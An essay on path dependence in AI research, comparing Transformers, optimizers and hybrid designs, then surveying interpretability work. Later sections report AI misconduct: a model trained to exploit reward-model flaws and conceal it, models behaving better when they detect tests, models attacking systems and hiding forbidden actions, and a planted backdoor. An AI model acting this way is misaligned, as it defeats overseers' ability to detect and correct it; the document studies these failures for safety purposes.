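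Balance measures how evenly the research is spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how popular each one is. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of research on topic *i* and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, it is

$$D = \sum_{i\neq j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

For example, if four topics are all at a distance of 1 from each other and each has a quarter of the research, *D* is 0.75. If one topic has 70% and the others have 10% each, *D* falls to 0.48, while the Weitzman measure stays the same because all four topics still exist.

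Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, even though 60% of the AI articles were published after 2018. The Weitzman measure levelled off at a different time. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of selecting and sorting papers, they again found growth followed by stagnation, and in some cases a decline.

They also compared articles that involved private companies with the rest, drawing equal random samples of 1,000 at a time. Company research was narrower on every measure. It concentrated on computer vision, language, advertising and the infrastructure for large models, and included less work on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. The difference was less clear in a comparison of 188 individual organisations. Only five of the 18 estimates clearly differed from zero, though all five showed companies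 to be narrower. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. Companies' influence has probably grown as researchers have moved to them. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020.

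*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2025 by measuring how much the wording and technical terms of randomly paired papers differ. The average difference hardly changed after 2015 in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line, slightly more slowly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this fall to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

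That result covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show whether AI research itself is still narrowing. If AI grew from a fifth of computer science papers to three fifths, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 36%. Computer science would then look more uniform even if AI research had become more varied.

A few topics in AI research have grown suddenly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, nearly a fifth of that year's papers. Some older subjects shrank. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), the five topics that declined most between 2019 and 2024 all belong to general machine learning, and include classical statistical inference and the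 theory of fairness. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found attention moving from improving architectures to safety, AI agents and models that combine text with images.

All of these studies count topics, which are a poor measure of how varied the techniques are. If a hundred laboratories used the same architecture for a hundred different purposes, the research would look diverse. Narrowing could also be useful if it saves researchers from dead ends, as Mateos-Garcia and Klinger acknowledge in an essay for the OECD. They still think it unwise to put nearly all AI research into one family of techniques whose weaknesses are well known.

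### Techniques that lost their lead

The case against lock-in is that AI researchers have often dropped standard techniques. Recurrent networks lost their lead despite having good software and many experts. The change was faster in image generation. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, largely replaced generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025.

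Some developers have also changed their optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch. AdamW, the usual choice for language models for years, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon, which the programmer Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in late 2024, treats the adjustment to a whole matrix as one object. Any such adjustment *M* combines several directions of change, some much stronger than others. Muon makes them all about equally strong:

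$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

The diagonal matrix *Σ* holds the strength of each direction, and Muon in effect sets every strength to 1. Jordan guessed that this helps because weak directions can matter a lot for learning, but had no proof.

The optimizer Muon first became known for setting speed records in training small models. In July 2025, less than a year after its introduction, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon. Another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, released GLM-4.5 the same month, also trained with Muon. DeepSeek had still used AdamW for its V3 model in December 2024. Switching optimizers is fairly easy because the optimizer plays no part once training ends, so users of the finished model don't have to change anything. Muon also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it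 runs well on existing chips.

Attention is harder to replace because it is part of the model itself. With full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons and one of 100,000 tokens about 5 billion. Alternatives that need less computation keep a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Hybrid models use one of these alternatives in most layers and full attention in the rest.

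| Model | Developer | Released | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | October 2025 | All |

MiniMax adopted a hybrid design and returned to full attention in under a year. Its engineers said the hybrid had matched full attention on standard tests, but larger versions were worse at multi-step reasoning. They also said the software for methods that need less computation was immature. The first reason concerns the design's merit, while the second concerns the difficulty of switching. The episode shows that a developer can reverse a major design choice from one model to the next. It also illustrates increasing returns, since full attention had better software because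 so many people already used it.

People who use AI models switch to newer ones more slowly than people who build them. According to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), the models in computer science papers published since 2023 were 4.9 years old on average. The most common was ResNet-152, a 2015 convolutional network for images, followed by BERT. This isn't necessarily lock-in, since an old model that is small, free and familiar may be good enough.

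Diffusion models, Muon and hybrid attention, which all spread quickly, run on chips that companies already own and rely on backpropagation. In each case, developers replaced one part and kept the rest. Capsule networks and spiking networks would need different chips or different ways of training, and neither has had comparable success. Lock-in would explain that pattern, but so would these networks simply being worse. Counting papers can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has put as much effort into tuning these networks as into tuning Transformers.

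## Controlled comparisons of standard techniques with their rivals

Entrenchment of a standard technique does harm only if a neglected rival would have served people better, for example by performing as well while being easier to understand. Researchers can test this by training models with each technique under the same conditions.

### What makes a comparison fair

More computation usually makes a model better, so a fair comparison gives both techniques the same amount. Researchers can measure computation by counting arithmetic operations or by timing the work on a particular chip. An operation count doesn't reflect how well a technique suits existing hardware, while chip time favours the kinds of technique the chip was designed to run.

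Both techniques also need equally careful tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues took a widely copied recipe based on OpenAI's GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The change let them train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Someone who compared a new optimizer with the original recipe could report that it doubled training speed, even if it was no better than the old optimizer properly tuned.

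A single test can mislead. An optimizer that leads halfway through training may fall behind by the end, and a technique that helps small models may do nothing for large ones. Scores also vary by chance, so testers need to repeat some runs with different seeds to learn how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision for almost a decade before Transformers began to replace them in 2020. Many researchers credited the attention mechanism for the Transformers' success. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) tested that belief by updating an old convolutional network, ResNet-50, one step at a time.

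With its original training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.1% of the test images in ImageNet, while Swin-T, a Transformer that uses about as much computation per image, classified 81.3%. "A ConvNet for the 2020s" first kept ResNet-50's architecture and trained it the way people trained vision Transformers, with a newer optimizer, more than three times as many passes through the data, and more distortion of the training images. Its accuracy rose to 78.8%, so the training recipe alone accounted for just over half of the gap. The paper then adopted features of the Transformer's layout, but not attention. For example, it enlarged the patches that layers process from 3 by 3 points to 7 by 7, and removed most of the activation functions between layers. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%.

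Liu and colleagues chose each change by its score on ImageNet, which probably inflates ConvNeXt's result there slightly, but ConvNeXt also matched or beat Swin at detecting objects in a separate set of photographs. Other researchers had already studied each change separately, but nobody had combined them all, perhaps because attention had moved to Transformers.

The remaining defence of vision transformers was that they would pull ahead with far more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained an existing family of convolutional networks, NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images at Google DeepMind. They compared the results with published ones for Transformers:

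| Model | Type | Pretraining, in core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chip | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The test isn't perfectly even. The Transformers were trained on a slightly different set of images, and Smith and colleagues estimated their training times on the TPU-v4 chip. NFNets also run better on that chip than on other hardware. Still, the differences in accuracy are tiny.

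For classifying images, then, the field switched to a technique that was about as good as a well-trained version of the old one. This looks like the harmless kind of path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis accept. Smith and colleagues mention one practical advantage of Transformers, that developers can use similar components for images and text. That advantage exists partly because Transformers were already standard for language, so it is also an example of increasing returns.

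Researchers in other fields have mistaken better resources for better techniques. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, which trains models to measure how similar two things are. A decade of apparent advances in that field were very small once researchers accounted for the growth in computing power.

### Changes to the Transformer that did not last

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but most had not been widely adopted. The reason may have been lock-in, or the changes may not have worked. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a mostly Google team rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase. The team gave each the same settings and compared it with a standard 223-million-parameter Transformer on language tasks and translation.

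Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, such as gated layers, or changes that made the model larger or slower. A few other helpful changes had been invented in the same codebase that the team was using. This may reflect a subtle kind of lock-in, in which a technique works best with the software and practices it was developed with. Implementation errors are a less likely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied approved them.

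Using the same settings for every model can favor the standard Transformer, because people originally chose those settings for it. The team therefore did extra tuning on one rival, the Universal Transformer, an early recurrent-depth design that applies the same layer repeatedly. Early in training, its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the standard model. The researchers tried 25 other configurations, and only two did better than the original. The best reached about 2.27, mostly by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2. That was still worse than the standard model, although 25 attempts are few compared with the years people had spent on ordinary Transformers.

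Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 changes, most of them newer, and larger models. With so many candidates, luck becomes a problem. If none of the 19 had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the probability of at least one false success would be

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$$

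After a correction for this, two changes raised the average score on 12 benchmarks at 1.2 billion parameters, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and five clearly lowered it. One of the two that helped then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds tried. Loss was sometimes a poor predictor of benchmark scores. One replacement for the usual attention formula raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the benchmark score by 16 points.

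These results make it less likely that the field has overlooked many easy improvements. But a shared codebase can put a rival technique at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues could test only a reduced version of one technique, HyperConnections, because their code could not accommodate the rest. Its inventors had reported gains on much bigger models than those in this comparison.

Wen and colleagues found that two fairly similar optimizers, AdamW and Lion, needed values about six times apart for a setting called weight decay, so using the same settings for both can greatly affect a comparison. A test with shared settings measures what a laboratory would gain by swapping in a new part without retuning. Researchers have to tune each part separately to find out whether the field picked the wrong one years ago.

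### Optimizers after equal tuning

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. This took too much computation for the largest models, so they predicted the best settings for those from the pattern at smaller sizes.

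Inventors had typically claimed that their optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best, including Muon, were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer improved benchmark scores.

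The unfair comparisons here had favoured the newer techniques. Someone who invents a technique has good reason to tune it carefully but little reason to tune the one it is meant to replace. So although habit and existing software help keep an established technique in use, published comparisons may make its rivals look better than they are.

If the figure of 1.1 held for larger models, developers who stuck with AdamW would have needed about a tenth more training computation, a significant but manageable expense. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. Moonshot nevertheless used a version of Muon for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so the prediction may not hold for models that big.

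Hardware also affected the ranking. Another team's benchmark had placed Muon behind some improved versions of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that team's use of fewer chips. Fewer chips suit smaller batches of text, which favour different optimizers.

### Transformers against hybrid models

Hybrid models are a more serious challenge to the standard Transformer. Several companies have adopted them, but MiniMax went back to full attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this disagreement partly to the lack of controlled comparisons at a large scale. Their team, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, already had a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, Olmo 3, and trained a matching hybrid for comparison.

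In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each token can attend only to nearby text. The hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones called Gated DeltaNet, which keep a running summary *S* of everything so far. For each new token, the layer updates the summary as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The last term stores a new value *v* under a label *k* of length 1. The rest fades and edits what the layer had already stored, using two numbers *α* and *β* between 0 and 1. Other hybrids, such as Kimi Linear, leave out the 2, so each update multiplies whatever the layer had stored under *k* by 1 − *β* (besides the general fading) and can only weaken it. With the 2, the multiplier is 1 − 2*β*, which can be negative, so the layer can also reverse a stored value. This would let it track whether a light is on after a long series of switch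 flicks. Ordinary Transformers can't do such tasks reliably when the series is long, but recurrent layers are bad at recalling exact details from a long text.

Merrill and colleagues included both kinds of layer because of mathematical results about what each can compute. The design was therefore deliberate, and based on theory rather than on looking inside trained models. They admit it isn't obvious why an ability to track switches should help with general knowledge questions, and offer a further theory to explain it.

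The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on web text with 35% less training data and computation. By the measure Reflection's team used for Beam, that is a compute efficiency of about 1.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the hybrid matched Olmo 3 with 49% less data. It was worse than Olmo 3 at code and general question answering after pretraining, but scored higher on all the main groups of tests after midtraining.

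The pretraining result is the most trustworthy, because the team changed more of the recipe after pretraining, such as by doubling the batch size in midtraining and merging the models from two separate runs. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the released hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the hybrid had also used a newer method of adapting to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture seems to explain less than half of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't settle MiniMax's problem, since Olmo 3 didn't use full attention in every layer.

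Hybrids may also need less computation and memory to run. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) calculates that, for a text of 8,000 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model made of Mamba layers, another recurrent design, needs about 18% less computation than a Transformer and about 95% less memory for the earlier text.

There is decent evidence that the pure Transformer is no longer the best design, at least for models of this size, and lock-in has not stopped companies from moving away from it.

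### The price of an intelligible model

Advocates of deliberate design care less about a 10% or 50% gain in efficiency than about whether people can understand the result. The efficiency lost by making a model intelligible is therefore a better test of their case. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured this loss at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small Transformers in which most parameters are zero.

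In an ordinary, dense model, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next step of the calculation, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers started with a dense model and removed connections by setting parameters to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over roughly the first half of training, they kept fewer and fewer parameters, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept across many neurons.

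The models learned to write Python code. To see how easy they were to understand, Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. They switched off everything else by fixing it at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit and left the rest running, the model failed at the task.

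The circuit for quotation marks had just nine connections. One neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and a later attention step copied that record to the end. Another circuit estimated how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. In this small case, knowing how the model worked let the researchers predict, before any test had shown it, that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

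Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. They have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. For a fixed number of neurons, removing more connections makes a model easier to understand but less capable. Adding neurons while keeping the number of connections fixed improves both.

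Some of this inefficiency comes from the hardware lottery. Modern chips move numbers in solid blocks and multiply them in special circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits can do about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip. Scattered zeros break up the blocks, so most of the chip's multiplications are by zero. Software that skips the zeros is already faster than the usual method when fewer than 1% of the parameters are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues couldn't yet use it in training. Their training method also leaves many neurons that do nothing.

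Better software could therefore narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even chips made for sparse models could never close it entirely. Such a chip would have to send each number to its own destination, and the extra wiring would take up space that a conventional chip uses for arithmetic. If they are right, part of the gap comes from physics and would exist whatever the field's history, though nobody has measured how large that part is.

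A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single connections instead of whole circuits. It compared OpenAI's sparse code model and a sparse model trained on simple stories with dense models. People could individually explain a substantial fraction of the connections remaining in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes models easier to interpret, but it doesn't reduce the compute that sparse models need.

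Small circuits are also an imperfect measure of understanding. The three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand took about a day each, though they were for tasks a beginner could do. Circuits for harder tasks might be huge even in a sparse model. On present evidence, companies would have to spend at least a hundred times as much for a model that people could understand only in part, so they have not overlooked a cheap, intelligible alternative. That figure applies to one ambitious method, and less thorough approaches might cost much less.

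### Rivals that nobody has developed

Even a fair test measures only how well a technique works now. In Arthur's second example, a careful comparison at the start would correctly favour technique A, but the field would end up worse off than if it had chosen B. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether another approach would be better is to invest similar time and energy in it.

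Equal tuning within an experiment doesn't solve this, because the standard technique already includes years of improvements. Gated layers were among the winners in the 2021 comparison, and by 2026 they were part of the baseline against which Zhao and colleagues tested new candidates. A rival that could have outperformed the Transformer of 2017 might do worse than today's version only because nobody has spent nine years improving the rival.

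Researchers can quickly transfer some of those improvements to a rival, as they did when they used ideas from Transformers to build ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. But convolutional networks had already been developed for decades, and they run well on ordinary chips. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a capsule network or a spiking network would perform with the same support.

Researchers can learn more by also measuring how fast a rival improves as people work on it. In Arthur's table, B gains 3 with every ten adopters and A gains 1, so even a modest trial would show that B improves faster. Many neglected techniques would show no such progress, and a funder could drop them without much regret. For weight-sparse models, the obvious trial is to fund the missing training software, which Gao and colleagues think is feasible to build, and measure how far the hundredfold overhead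 falls.

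## Experiments in using interpretability to guide training and design

Building a whole model to be intelligible takes a lot of resources, but understanding just one aspect of an ordinary model can also help. Researchers have used this partial understanding to predict good training settings, design parts of an architecture, influence what a model learns, and find deliberately planted faults.

### Predicting settings for large models

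Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. The best rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, so for years they had to guess how far to lower it. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced much of this guesswork with a calculation.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. In an untrained network the parameters are random, so many of the terms cancel out. The changes made by training mostly don't cancel, because the algorithm picks each one to push the total in the same direction. With Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW descends, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate *η* at every step. A neuron with *n* inputs of typical size *x* therefore changes its output by about

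$$\Delta y \approx \eta\,n\,x$$

At the same learning rate, a network 16 times as wide changes its outputs about 16 times as much per step, which can make training unstable. Dividing the rate by 16 prevents this. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the corresponding rate at a width of 4,096 is about 0.0006. The full method has separate rules for the first and last layers and for the starting parameters.

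Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which then beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. GPT-3 may have been easy to beat, since Wen and colleagues later found that a recipe based on it had a badly chosen learning rate. The theory behind the transfer covers only width. Yang and colleagues relied on experiments for depth and batch size, and still found the small model's settings by trial and error.

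Even so, this is a clear case of understanding replacing guesswork. But like the calculation that kept signals steady in Beam, it concerns the size of the numbers in a network and doesn't help anyone work out what the model has learned.

### Designing parts of an architecture

The design of the H3 architecture drew more on research into what happens inside trained models. Amodei recounts that some of the first mechanisms Anthropic's researchers found in language models copied text and matched simple patterns. One of these is the induction head. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" appears again, an induction head uses the earlier mention to make "Curie" more likely to come next.

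Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), used this finding to improve state space models, an alternative to attention. These recurrent layers, which have roots in control theory, process long texts efficiently, but at the time they predicted language worse than Transformers. To find out why, the team trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does. In the other, it had to look up the value paired with a given key. Attention scored 100% on the marker task, while an existing state space layer scored about 36%.

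The team then designed a layer to supply the missing ability. From each token it computes a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V*, and combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{memory}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

The shift delays each key so that it lines up with the value of a later token. Multiplying the key and value then records that the later token followed the earlier one. The memory step stores these records, and multiplying by the query picks out the relevant one. H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly. On ordinary web text, its perplexity was within 0.4 of a Transformer's at 125 million parameters, and a version that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0.

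H3's successor, Mamba, adapted this layer, and AI21 Labs used Mamba in its hybrid model Jamba. A discovery about how Transformers work therefore helped researchers build a competing architecture. It's hard to say how much interpretability contributed, because researchers were already testing models on key-and-value recall in 2016, years before anyone described induction heads.

In another case, understanding came mostly after the improvement. An attention head gives every earlier token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights:

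$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so that a head can contribute almost nothing. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The model also predicted text better, trained more stably and performed better on long texts. Alibaba, where most of the team worked, adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next.

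The team found this gate by comparing more than 30 variants and then studied why it worked. Evan Miller, a programmer, had instead started from the formula, arguing in a 2023 blog post that adding 1 to the denominator would let a head contribute almost nothing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 use a similar fix, with a learned number in place of the 1. Trial and error and deliberate design produced different solutions to the same problem within a couple of years.

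### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to go further and control what a model learns from each piece of text. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the arithmetic from the pirate voice in McGrath's example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features. Another AI model can then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

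The gradient is the direction in which training pushes the model. Goodfire estimates how much a text of *T* tokens would affect feature *f* as

$$c_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t)$$

Here *a* is how active the feature is at token *t*, *d* is the feature's direction in the model's internal activity, and *g* is the gradient at that token. The score is large if the feature is active and training pushes along its direction. On the pirate text, features for arithmetic and pirate speech scored highly, but so did features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So", which a developer reading the text might not have thought to check for.

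McGrath admits that the pirate problem has easier solutions, such as writing the same sums in plain English. The method would be more useful where developers don't know what a dataset will teach a model. McGrath imagines a model, guided by a written constitution, monitoring every training step and selecting which lessons to keep. However, the company's current methods mostly work on relatively simple behaviours.

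Its main published result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, answer about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law and biology. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web searches to check the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the results of these checks from Gemma's internal activity.

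When a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes estimated how well each withdrawal or correction dealt with the error, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma accordingly. Scoring a response this way cost about one ninetieth as much as having Gemini check it. These probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could change what Gemma wrote but not how the copy represented that text.

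The complete system hallucinated 58% less often than the original model, with no loss on standard benchmarks. But only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from fixing flagged claims, and the remaining 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. The 58% reduction also required generating 32 candidate fixes each time and using the probes to choose the best. Applying the same monitoring to the original Gemma and inserting its own fixes reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% without any reinforcement learning.

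A large part of the benefit therefore came from watching the model closely rather than from changing what it learned. The experiment also required less understanding of the model than the pirate example suggests. A probe can detect a model's uncertainty about a claim even if nobody knows how the model stores facts or why it makes them up. That makes probes practical now, but it also makes this result only modest evidence for deliberate design.

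### Finding a planted fault

Olah hoped above all that interpretability would catch problems before a model was released. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an auditing game that Olah's team at OpenAI played to measure progress. One researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

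In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit such flaws, and it came to pursue high scores even when users would not want the result. It also learned not to admit this when asked.

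Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. The three that had its parameters and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only talk to it did not. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents, so the game doesn't show that interpretability was necessary.

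In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its usual pre-release checks could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hid its intentions would be harder to catch.

Interpretability has also helped with a problem that researchers did not deliberately introduce. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. They had answered an important question about a commercial model without fully understanding how it worked. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cited this work as a strong influence in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

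### Where interpretability stands in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed Nanda's team. In March 2025 it reported testing whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A plain probe on the model's raw activity did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request missing from the probe's training data. Probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This matters for Goodfire's programme because its analysis of the pirate text depends on a sparse autoencoder, whereas its success with hallucinations used probes.

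Later that year, Nanda and colleagues turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and decided to judge methods by measurable results. Part of interpretability research now advances by trial and error too. This should help researchers discard explanations that sound good but are useless. It could also lead them to neglect slow work on basic mechanisms, which may take years to improve any score.

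Others think that full understanding may be closer than it looks. Anthropic's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had concluded that most neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes this conclusion in a 2026 essay. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% had one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If much of the apparent jumble does come from weak tools and older architectures, as this suggests, developers might be able to understand ordinary models without enforcing sparsity, as OpenAI did in its experimental ones. Africa describes the idea as a working hypothesis, and its most optimistic form as highly speculative. Even if every neuron had a clear function, researchers would still have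 to work out how thousands of them act together.

Amodei's target for Anthropic is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That date is near, but the field is probably not close to meeting the target. Amodei compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan, which doctors use to diagnose a disease and then to check whether treatment is working. In 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within five to ten years, a longer timeline than the 2027 target. It is also unclear what would count as meeting the target, since nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

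Lindsey's update of December 2026 reads more like a list of urgent needs. Anthropic's models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the interpretability team was helping to work out why. It was also trying to detect misaligned thinking that models leave out of their written reasoning. Most of its work was meant to be useful within 18 months. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", a problem McGrath hopes to solve by controlling each lesson a model learns. For now, the team is better able to investigate what a model did than to predict what a change in training will do.

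### Training on the tools used for testing

Olah and colleagues warned in 2018 that using interpretability tools in training might teach a model to fool the tools' users. McGrath agrees that this happens if developers train a model directly to lower a probe's reading.

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can't fool the probe by rearranging its own internal activity. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy processes as if they were true. But McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's internal activity. This is encouraging evidence that training with a probe doesn't always ruin it. Hallucination may be an easy case, though, because a model that merely gets facts wrong has no incentive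 to hide its errors from a probe, whereas a deceptive model might.

McGrath's proposal to keep separate tools for training and testing also makes practical sense. Developers use training tools constantly, so these have to run quickly, while a test before release can take much longer. One candidate for testing is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

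How well this works depends on whether the tools miss different faults. Suppose a model would have 1,000 faults, but developers use one tool during training to find and remove 900 of them. A second tool that also detects 90% of faults would find about 90 of the remaining 100 if its misses were independent of the first tool's. If it tended to miss the same faults, it might find only 20, and the model would look much safer than it was. Developers could estimate the overlap by planting faults, as in the auditing game, and recording which ones each tool misses. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

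### Deliberate design against automated search

In 2019, Olah wondered whether deliberate design could beat automated search, which then meant neural architecture search. Automated search now also includes AI systems that do research by themselves.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe Anthropic's experiment with ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested each one on a smaller model, with about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the system had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the system from the researchers' ideas did not improve its results.

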